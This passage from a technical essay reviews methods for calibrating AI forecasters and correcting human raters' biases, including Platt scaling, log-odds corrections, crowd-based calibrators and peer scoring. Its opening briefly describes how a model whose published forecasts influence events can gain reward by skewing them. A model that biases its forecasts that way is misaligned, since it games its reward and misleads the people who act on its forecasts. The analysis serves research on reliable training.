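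The bias is smaller when the forecast has less influence on the outcome. If a government has a 70% chance of falling, and each point the forecast rises above 70% raises that chance by a tenth of a point, the forecast with the highest expected reward is 72.5%. The true chance is then 70.25%.

Training on past questions gives no such incentive, because the outcomes are already fixed. Training on live questions gives little if the developer keeps the forecasts private until the events resolve. The danger arises when a developer publishes a model's forecasts, lets people act on them, and then uses the outcomes as rewards. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists this feedback between forecasts and events among the problems that still need methods.

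### Correcting forecasts afterwards

A developer can also leave the model alone and adjust its probabilities. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, did this at the investment firm Bridgewater. In their system, several copies of a model search the news and forecast independently. A supervising model looks into their disagreements and combines the results. A final step, called Platt scaling, adjusts the probability:

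ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = a × ln(p/(1 − p)) + b

Here p is the original forecast and p′ the corrected one. The developer chooses a and b to fit a set of resolved questions. Forecasts move away from 50% if a is above 1 and towards it if a is below 1. With a = 1.5 and b = 0, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%. When there are two options, raising the temperature to 2.5, as Anthropic's researchers did, is the same as applying this correction with a = 0.4.

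Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge, so they needed to push forecasts closer to 0% or 100%. For example, a model might say 60% when the right forecast is 85%. They suggest that RLHF is the likely cause, which would mean that raters taught the models to be cautious rather than bold.

Their report doesn't support this with a comparison of models before and after RLHF, and raters in the studies of preference data tended to rate cautious answers lower. Averaging forecasts can also cause hedging. Suppose two copies of a model start from even odds, find unrelated clues of equal strength, and each correctly forecast 70% from their own clue. Their average is 70%, but the two clues together justify 84%. Not every model hedges. In Levy's calibration test of DeepSeek-R1, events that the model put at 60–70% happened only about half the time. A developer therefore has to fit the correction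 to each system.

Platt scaling fits only two parameters, so a few hundred resolved questions may be enough, whereas the training runs used thousands. It can undo a rater's preference for confidence as long as the bias distorts all questions in the same way. If raters pushed election forecasts up by ten points and economic forecasts down by ten, a single curve fitted to both might correct neither. Platt scaling also can't separate events that the model has all forecast at 100%.

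The correction also keeps forecasts in the same order, so it can't improve discrimination. In the Polymarket experiment, perfect recalibration of the untrained model would have lowered its Brier score by about 0.008 if its errors were the same size at every level of confidence, and by more if they were uneven. Training with the modified GRPO lowered the score by 0.023, so the training probably improved discrimination as well. Developers can use both methods by training a model and then correcting its remaining errors.

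### How the best systems compare with people

The usual human standard is the superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new questions, compares superforecasters with language models. Lee and colleagues report that in the summer of 2024, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 on the benchmark, compared with 0.121 for the public's median forecast and 0.122 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By late 2025, the ForecastBench scores of Alur and colleagues' system were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters.

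Prices in markets with many active traders are harder to match. On 1,610 questions from such markets, the same system did slightly worse than the market price. In the *AlphaBet* tests, which covered events from March to May 2026, the probability that the trained model gave the actual outcome was on average about 67% of the probability the crowd gave it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 69%. These models could search only a news archive, and stronger models have appeared since, so the results probably understate what the best systems of late 2026 can do.

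Equal scores can also overstate a model's skill. About half of the ForecastBench questions that Paleka and colleagues counted came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed a few templates. A model that can search the web may find the crowd's forecast and copy it. Han and colleagues did not block prediction markets, and they note that similar systems usually don't either.

Paleka and colleagues propose giving every system the market price and measuring how much the system improves on it. In a similar test, combining the forecasts from Alur and colleagues' system with the market price gave better results than the price alone, so the system had found something that the traders had missed.

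## Statistical correction of raters

Many questions won't resolve in time to supply a training reward. If a developer wants a model to forecast whether a country will still have a monarchy in 2070, raters' judgement will be the only source of feedback for decades. The developer can still measure raters' errors on questions with known answers and correct for the same errors on unresolved ones. This is fairly straightforward for probabilities that raters state themselves, but much harder for a preference for confident answers, which shows up only in the answers raters choose.

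### Correcting a rater's own probabilities

A developer can correct a rater's probabilities if it knows the outcomes of some of the questions the rater judged. The standard correction is the linear-in-log-odds model, which has the same formula as the Platt scaling that Alur and colleagues applied to an AI forecaster. The model raises the rater's stated odds to the power a and multiplies the result by e^b. The developer chooses the a and b that give the corrected probabilities the best log score on the known outcomes. A slope, a, below 1 means that the rater's probabilities were too extreme, and a positive intercept, b, means that they were too low.

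*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) measured the slope in 300 online novices. The participants saw photographs of white blood cells and gave the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can indicate cancer. Almost half of their answers were at most 10% or at least 90%, but they were on the right side of 50% only about 70% of the time. The average slope was 0.285 in one of the three groups and nearly the same in the other two.

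A stated 90% means odds of 9 to 1. Since 9^0.285 is about 1.87, the corrected probability is 1.87/2.87, or about 65%. The table shows the effect of three slopes when b is zero.

| Stated probability | Slope 0.285 | Slope 0.5 | Slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 53% | 55% | 69% |
| 70% | 56% | 60% | 84% |
| 90% | 65% | 75% | 99% |
| 99% | 79% | 91% | 99.99% |

A stated 100% has infinite log-odds, so the developer has to cap it first, for example at 99%.

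The known questions need to cover the whole probability scale. If events that a rater puts at 80% happen 70% of the time, the rater's probabilities may be too extreme (a = 0.61, b = 0) or too high across the scale (a = 1, b = −0.54). Both corrections turn 80% into 70%, but the first turns 20% into 30% and the second turns it into 13%.

A developer also can't use a slope estimated from another group. In the IARPA tournament, forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time, which, taken alone, implies a slope of about 0.75. With that slope, a stated 90% becomes 84% instead of 65%.

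Raters still seem to need correction when they are paid by a proper score. In Hegeman and colleagues' final test, each participant's chance of a $4 bonus depended on their Brier score, but the slope in one group was still only about 0.33.

### Training a model on corrected judgements

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering*, tested whether this correction improves a model trained on the judgements. They gave the same task to 400 novices and then to users of DiagnosUs, an app on which many medical students and other skilled people label medical images for prizes. They fitted a separate a and b for each person, using images with known answers, and used these values to correct that person's other judgements. They then averaged the corrected probabilities for each image and labelled the image "blast" if the average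 was above 50%. Finally, they trained an image classifier on the labels.

| Share correct | Novices, uncorrected | Novices, corrected | Skilled, uncorrected | Skilled, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 65.3% | 65.4% | 68.7% | 68.2% |
| Labels from the average | 81.6% | 85.1% | 88.3% | 96.7% |
| Image classifier | 86.0% | 86.9% | 89.2% | 96.0% |

The correction did not make individual people more accurate, because it mostly leaves a judgement on the same side of 50%. It improved the averages by reducing the influence of overconfident people. For example, if one person says 95% and two others say 30% each, the average is 52% and the label is "blast". If the first person's slope is 0.285 and the others are well calibrated, the correction lowers the 95% to 70% and the average to 43%, which changes the label.

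The correction also reduced the number of judgements needed. When the judgements came from skilled people, a classifier trained on five corrected judgements per image was right 89.5% of the time, about as often as one trained on all the uncorrected judgements, which averaged 52 per image.

As few as six known images per person produced most of the gain for novices. With so little data, the fitted slope is often near zero, which turns all of a person's answers into about 50% and effectively removes a poor judge from the average. This improves yes-or-no labels, but a developer who wants accurate probabilities will need more data. Hegeman and colleagues note that estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 judgements or more.

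These experiments used images, where an expert could see the right answer. There is some evidence that the method also works for forecasting. In earlier work cited by Epping and colleagues, Brandon Turner and others found that the same formula improved people's combined forecasts on 176 questions, such as whether Greece would default on its debt.

### Why averages often need the opposite correction

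An individual's probabilities usually need a slope below 1, but an average of many people's probabilities often needs one above 1. Jonathan Baron, Barbara Mellers and colleagues explained why in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014).

Their first reason is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Suppose the right forecast is 95%. One person gives that forecast, and two others miss it by equal amounts in log-odds, one too high and one too low. The three might say 95%, 99% and 72%. The average is 89%, because the high forecast is only 4 percentage points off while the low one is 23 points off. The median is still 95%.

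The second reason, which also affects the median, is that each forecaster has only part of the group's evidence. In the earlier example, two copies of a model with unrelated clues averaged 70% when 84% was justified, and a slope of 2 corrects the average to 84%. If both had read the same article, 70% would be right and the slope should be 1. Raters who all judge the same model's answer probably share most of their evidence, so their average may need little sharpening.

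*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened without this step in a field experiment on DiagnosUs. In the experiment, 290 people judged images, only one in five of which showed a blast. Correcting each person's probabilities and then averaging them produced the worst-calibrated labels of all the methods tested. In one set of these labels, roughly 75% of the images with averages between 29% and 43% showed blasts.

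Caution about a rare event can explain this. Before looking, each person should put the odds of a blast at 1 to 4, or 20%. If a person then spots a sign that is three times as common with a blast as without one, the odds become 3 to 4, or 43%. If two people each spot such a sign and the signs are unrelated, their combined evidence could justify odds of 9 to 4, or 69%, but the average of their estimates is still 43%.

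This average of 43% needs to move up, away from the base rate of 20%. Moving it away from 50% would lower it and make it worse. The right correction therefore has a steeper slope (here a = 2) and a positive intercept (b = 1.39). When Epping and colleagues fitted a second correction to the averages, the share of blasts that the labels missed fell from about 55% to 9%, and only about 3% of other cells were mislabeled. A developer should fit this second correction on averages of the same number of raters as the averages it will correct, since the right slope depends on how many independent clues an average contains.

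Check questions can change how raters judge other questions. In the same experiment, some participants received feedback on a set of images that was 20% blasts, and others on a set that was 50% blasts. The second group missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms on the remaining images, although the share of blasts there was the same for both groups. If most of a developer's check questions resolved yes, raters might similarly give higher probabilities on the other questions.

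### A skilled model with human caution

Corrected judgements can still be a poor training target for a model that becomes better than the people who made them. Hegeman and colleagues used a classifier trained to reproduce the average of skilled people's probabilities, with corrections applied both to each person's probabilities and to the average. The classifier was right about 94% of the time, but it was only as confident as a human would be, which was too low for its accuracy.

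The classifier had learned the rater's figure rather than the true frequency, as any forecaster does when rewarded for closeness to that figure. *Harnessing Human Uncertainty to Train More Accurate and Aligned AI Systems* describes how researchers built such classifiers, and its abstract reports the same trade-off between good calibration and matching human uncertainty.

The remedy is to correct the finished model against outcomes as well. Hegeman and colleagues fitted a new slope to the classifier's probabilities, which lowered the calibration part of its Brier score from 0.036 to 0.005. The corrected classifier gave probabilities of at most 10% or at least 90% for more than 80% of the images.

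They then compared how well the two versions trained novices. One group practiced on 100 images while seeing the overcautious classifier's probabilities. When these novices judged new images alone, their average slope was 0.547, up from 0.291. At a slope of 0.547, a stated 90% corresponds to 77%. Novices who saw the well-calibrated version's probabilities, or only its yes-or-no predictions, hardly improved.

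Showing raters suitably cautious forecasts before they start work might therefore reduce the correction their ratings need. But the participants seem to have copied a general level of certainty without learning which images deserved more of it, and the test took place in the same session. The result also suggests that raters who spend all day reading an overconfident model's forecasts may adopt its confidence and then approve its overconfident forecasts.

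### Learning from outcomes and crowds together

In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) combined noisy outcomes with possibly biased crowd forecasts in the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator. The calibrator is a small language model (1 billion parameters) that reads a question and another model's forecast and produces a corrected forecast.

The calibrator gives a distribution over possible probabilities instead of a single number. It builds this distribution from beta distributions, which are curves between 0 and 1 defined by two parameters. Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20) both have an average of 60%, but the first has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and the second has one of 7. The average serves as the forecast, and the spread shows how unsure the calibrator is about it.

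Training rewards the calibrator with the log score of its curve's average on the actual outcome. This score can't determine the spread, because curves with the same average earn the same score however wide they are. A second term therefore rewards the calibrator for matching the spread of human forecasts on the question. For questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, Dai and colleagues used the individual forecasts. For Polymarket questions, they used the prices at different times, which show how far opinion moved rather than how much people disagreed at any moment.

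They trained the calibrator on 7,824 questions and tested it on 1,614 later ones. These are the results for forecasts by Claude Sonnet 4.

| Method | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's stated forecast | 0.146 | 0.104 | 0.723 |
| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.034 | 0.723 |
| Calibrator trained on outcomes | 0.128 | 0.036 | 0.732 |
| Calibrator trained on outcomes and crowds | 0.125 | 0.027 | 0.742 |
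| Human crowd | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.958 |

Platt scaling was enough to achieve most of the improvement in the Brier score. Crowd forecasts added a little more, mainly by improving discrimination. For two Qwen models' forecasts, adding crowd forecasts raised the AUC but slightly increased the calibration error.

The calibrator's advantage over Platt scaling was clearer on questions from a new source, Kalshi, another prediction market. On 3,208 Kalshi questions, Platt scaling raised the calibration error of Qwen3-32B's forecasts from 0.097 to 0.148, while the calibrator lowered it to 0.059. A correction that ignores the question's content, as Platt scaling does, may fail when the mix of questions changes.

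Using a crowd as a target brings back the crowd's biases, though the outcomes limit the damage. In a simplified version with a single probability, let q be the true chance, c the crowd's forecast and w the weight on the crowd. The best report is then

(q + w × c)/(1 + w)

If training gives equal weight to the outcome and the crowd's forecast, the model learns to forecast 75% when the true chance is 70% and the crowd's forecast is 80%. The crowds in the training data were good forecasters, with a Brier score of 0.085. Forecasts from raters paid by the example would probably be a worse target and deserve a smaller weight.

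### Scoring forecasts when no outcome is available

Several methods reward forecasters without waiting for an outcome, usually by comparing people with one another. They work well against carelessness and random error, but an error that all the raters share is harder to correct. For example, every rater might believe the government has an 80% chance of falling when the true chance is 70%.

Reciprocal scoring asks forecasters to predict the median forecast of another group of skilled forecasters, and rewards them for coming close. This encourages them to do serious research if they expect the other group to do the same. In the example, the other group's median is 80%, so even a forecaster who had worked out the correct 70% would do best by answering 80% if they knew what the others believed.

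In a self-resolving market, forecasters take turns revising a public probability. The market may end at random after each turn, and it then scores earlier forecasts against the final one instead of the outcome. The last forecaster has seen everyone else's forecasts and has some information of their own, so the final forecast should be the best informed. But more information doesn't help if everyone misreads it in the same way. In the example, the last forecaster says 80%, and the market rewards earlier forecasters who said the same.

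Peer prediction rewards a rater according to how well their answer predicts another rater's answer to the same question. With the right formula, raters earn the highest rewards by answering honestly, as long as the other raters are honest too. But raters can also earn high rewards by all using the same shortcut. For example, if everyone marks the more confident of two forecasts as better, their answers predict one another perfectly.

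Dražen Prelec and colleagues introduced a related method, "surprisingly popular" voting, for tasks where most people may be wrong. As *Improving Crowdsourcing-Based Image Classification Through Expanded Input Elicitation and Machine Learning* describes it, each person gives an answer and predicts what others will say. The method then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted, so it can overturn a mistaken majority.

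Suppose 60% of people think Sydney is Australia's capital and expect 90% of others to agree. The other 40% know it isn't, but expect 70% of people to think it is. The average prediction for "Sydney" is 82%, well above the actual 60%, so the method rejects that answer. This works because a minority knows both the right answer and that most people get it wrong. If all the raters wrongly think the government has an 80% chance of falling and expect everyone else to agree, their predictions match the actual responses, so the method can't detect the error.

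Using language models as the other raters may not help much. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that people's and language models' prediction errors were positively correlated in forecasting and social science. Telling the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it. Agreement between a person and a model is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources.

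Majority voting can strengthen a shared error. If each rater independently makes the same mistake 60% of the time, a majority of seven makes it 71% of the time. Epping and colleagues found that when only 10% of the images showed blasts, students working alone missed 51% of the blasts and majorities of seven missed more.

Consistency checks compare a rater's answers with the rules of probability instead of with other people's answers. The simplest check is to ask for the probability of an event and of its opposite, as Cho and Koshiyama did with language models. This catches a bias towards high numbers, since 80% for the government falling and 40% for its survival add up to 120%. But it misses probabilities that are too extreme in both directions, because 80% and 20% add up to 100% even when the true chances are 70% and 30%.

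Multiplying probabilities can also reveal that error. Suppose the government has a 70% chance of falling and, if it falls, an early election has a 70% chance of following. The chance of both is 49%. A rater who reports 70% chances as 80% will say 80% for each step but about 48% for both together, because over-extremity hardly changes probabilities near 50%. The two 80% answers imply 64% for both, which conflicts with the rater's 48%. Every rater with this error would give conflicting answers.

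The check doesn't show which of the three answers is wrong. It also can't detect errors when the answers are consistent with each other, such as 80%, 80% and 64%. The developer needs at least some outcomes to rule out such errors.

### Correcting a taste for confidence

All the corrections so far apply to probabilities that people state. A rater with calibrated beliefs may still choose a forecast of 90% over one of 70% because it sounds more knowledgeable. Recalibrating that rater's probabilities would not correct this preference, because they are already calibrated.

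To keep the confidence of the model's prose from affecting the reward, a developer can ask raters for their own probabilities without showing them the model's answer, then correct and average those probabilities to produce a target. The target is limited by the raters' knowledge, however, which is a serious disadvantage if the model already forecasts better than they do.

If raters do choose between answers, the developer has to estimate their taste and subtract it from the reward. For an event with a 70% probability, the earlier raters who liked confidence chose a forecast of 80% over one of 60% in 69% of comparisons, and 80% over 70% in 55%. These two figures were enough to recover λ = 0.2.

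The estimate is sensitive to small errors in the percentages. If the second figure came out as 57% instead of 55%, the same calculation would give λ = 0.34. Subtracting that much would leave the reward with a bias against confidence (λ = −0.14), and the best report for the 70% event would fall to 63%. A two-point error is quite likely by chance, since the standard error of a percentage based on about 620 comparisons is two points.

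Choosing better comparisons helps more than adding comparisons. When raters choose between forecasts of 80% and 70%, the difference in accuracy is tiny, so their choices provide little information about how much they value accuracy. If the developer compares 95% with 70% instead, a two-point error changes the estimate of λ only from 0.20 to 0.21.

The comparisons should also include forecasts below 50%. Above 50%, a preference for confidence and extra trust in high numbers both add a bonus that rises linearly with the forecast, so raters' choices can't distinguish the two biases. But if an event has a 30% chance, a rater who prefers confidence favours a forecast of 20%, while one who puts extra trust in high numbers favours 40%.

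This method requires questions whose true probabilities the developer knows fairly well, such as draws from a known distribution or events with a reliable market price. A developer can correct a finished reward model without estimating λ, but then can't tell how much of the bias came from the raters.

### Why choices alone can't identify a bias

Without such questions, the developer faces a more basic problem, which Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann described in 2018. What a person does depends on both what they want and how they turn those wants into choices, and many combinations of the two can produce the same behaviour. Raters who favour bold forecasts may have a mistaken belief or may like confidence, as in the earlier example. In principle, they could even want timid forecasts and always choose the opposite of what they want.

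Observing more choices of the same kind doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't help either, since some of the absurd combinations are at least as simple as the true one.

To correct raters' errors, a developer has to assume something about the raters, most naturally that they want forecasts to be accurate. If outcomes are known, any systematic departure from accuracy then counts as an error. But this assumption can be wrong. Skilled participants in the first DiagnosUs experiment tended to overestimate the chance of a blast, and Epping and colleagues suggest that this was because most of them had medical backgrounds, where missing a cancer is worse than raising a false alarm. Removing that tendency is still right for a probability forecast, but in a treatment recommendation it might discard something the raters rightly care about.

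Researchers have also tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) describes a 2019 attempt by Rohin Shah and colleagues, who used demonstrations across similar tasks and concluded that learning a bias is difficult without prior knowledge of it.

Even rough knowledge of a person's bias seems to help. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with various biases, such as short-sightedness and optimism, and tried to infer their goals from their actions. Treating a biased person as rational apart from random mistakes could give worse results than ignoring the person's behaviour. Assuming the right type of bias worked better than assuming rationality, even when the assumed strength was only roughly right. For raters, this suggests that including a confidence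 term with a rough estimate of λ may be better than leaving the term out.

Chan and colleagues also found that some biased behaviour reveals more about a person's goals than perfectly rational behaviour does, provided the bias is modelled correctly. For example, if a rater makes random mistakes more often when two forecasts are close in quality, the rater's choices show how much better one forecast is, whereas the choices of a rater who never makes mistakes show only which one is better.

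Hong and colleagues asked how accurate a model of a person has to be to infer their reward. Their first theorem shows that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, the assumed model can be almost exactly right everywhere and the inferred reward can still have a squared error more than half the largest possible. To prove this, they altered the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, which they consider unlikely in practice.

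Their second theorem is more hopeful, but needs an added assumption. Roughly, as the reward for something rises, a choice that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again. In mathematical terms, the logarithm of each choice's probability has to curve downwards by at least an amount c as the reward's parameters vary. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour and the assumed model. Halving D halves the bound on the error. When c is small, meaning that the choices barely distinguish one reward from another, the bound allows a large error even if the model is good. Comparing forecasts of 80% and 70% to estimate λ runs into the same kind of difficulty.

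In experiments with simulated biases and with real people playing a simple computer game, small errors in the model of the person did not cause large errors in the reward. The theorems and experiments concern people who demonstrate a task, so they apply only by analogy to raters who compare forecasts.

### Raters who change as they work

Using a single slope or λ also means assuming that a rater makes the same errors all day. If a rater's slope fell from 0.5 to 0.3 during a session, a stated 90% would mean 75% at the start and 66% at the end. One correction fitted to the whole session would convert 90% to about 71% throughout.

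The distressing working conditions that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe could cause this kind of drift. For example, people who label harmful content might still be under strain when they later compare chatbot answers. If raters under the same conditions shift together, they will still agree with one another, so the usual agreement checks will not reveal the change. This is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not measured drift in raters, and they note that there is little direct public evidence about strain in preference ranking.

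Measurements from other labelling work are mixed. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth or seventh batch, and agreement between the labellers fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became common. This is consistent with people paying less attention as the work goes on.

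Two annotators in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) marked examples of a rhetorical device in research papers as annoying or not. They were more consistent. When they unknowingly saw 80 items again, one gave the same label to 61 of them and the other to 67. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% to 10.0% for recent papers, but it jumped between two batches labelled on different days and stayed flat within each.

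A developer can check whether raters are stable by repeating some comparisons without telling them, and whether the correction still fits by including questions with known outcomes in every session. If the correction needed changes from day to day, the developer can fit a separate intercept for each day and keep a common slope, which takes far fewer questions with known outcomes than refitting the whole correction from scratch.
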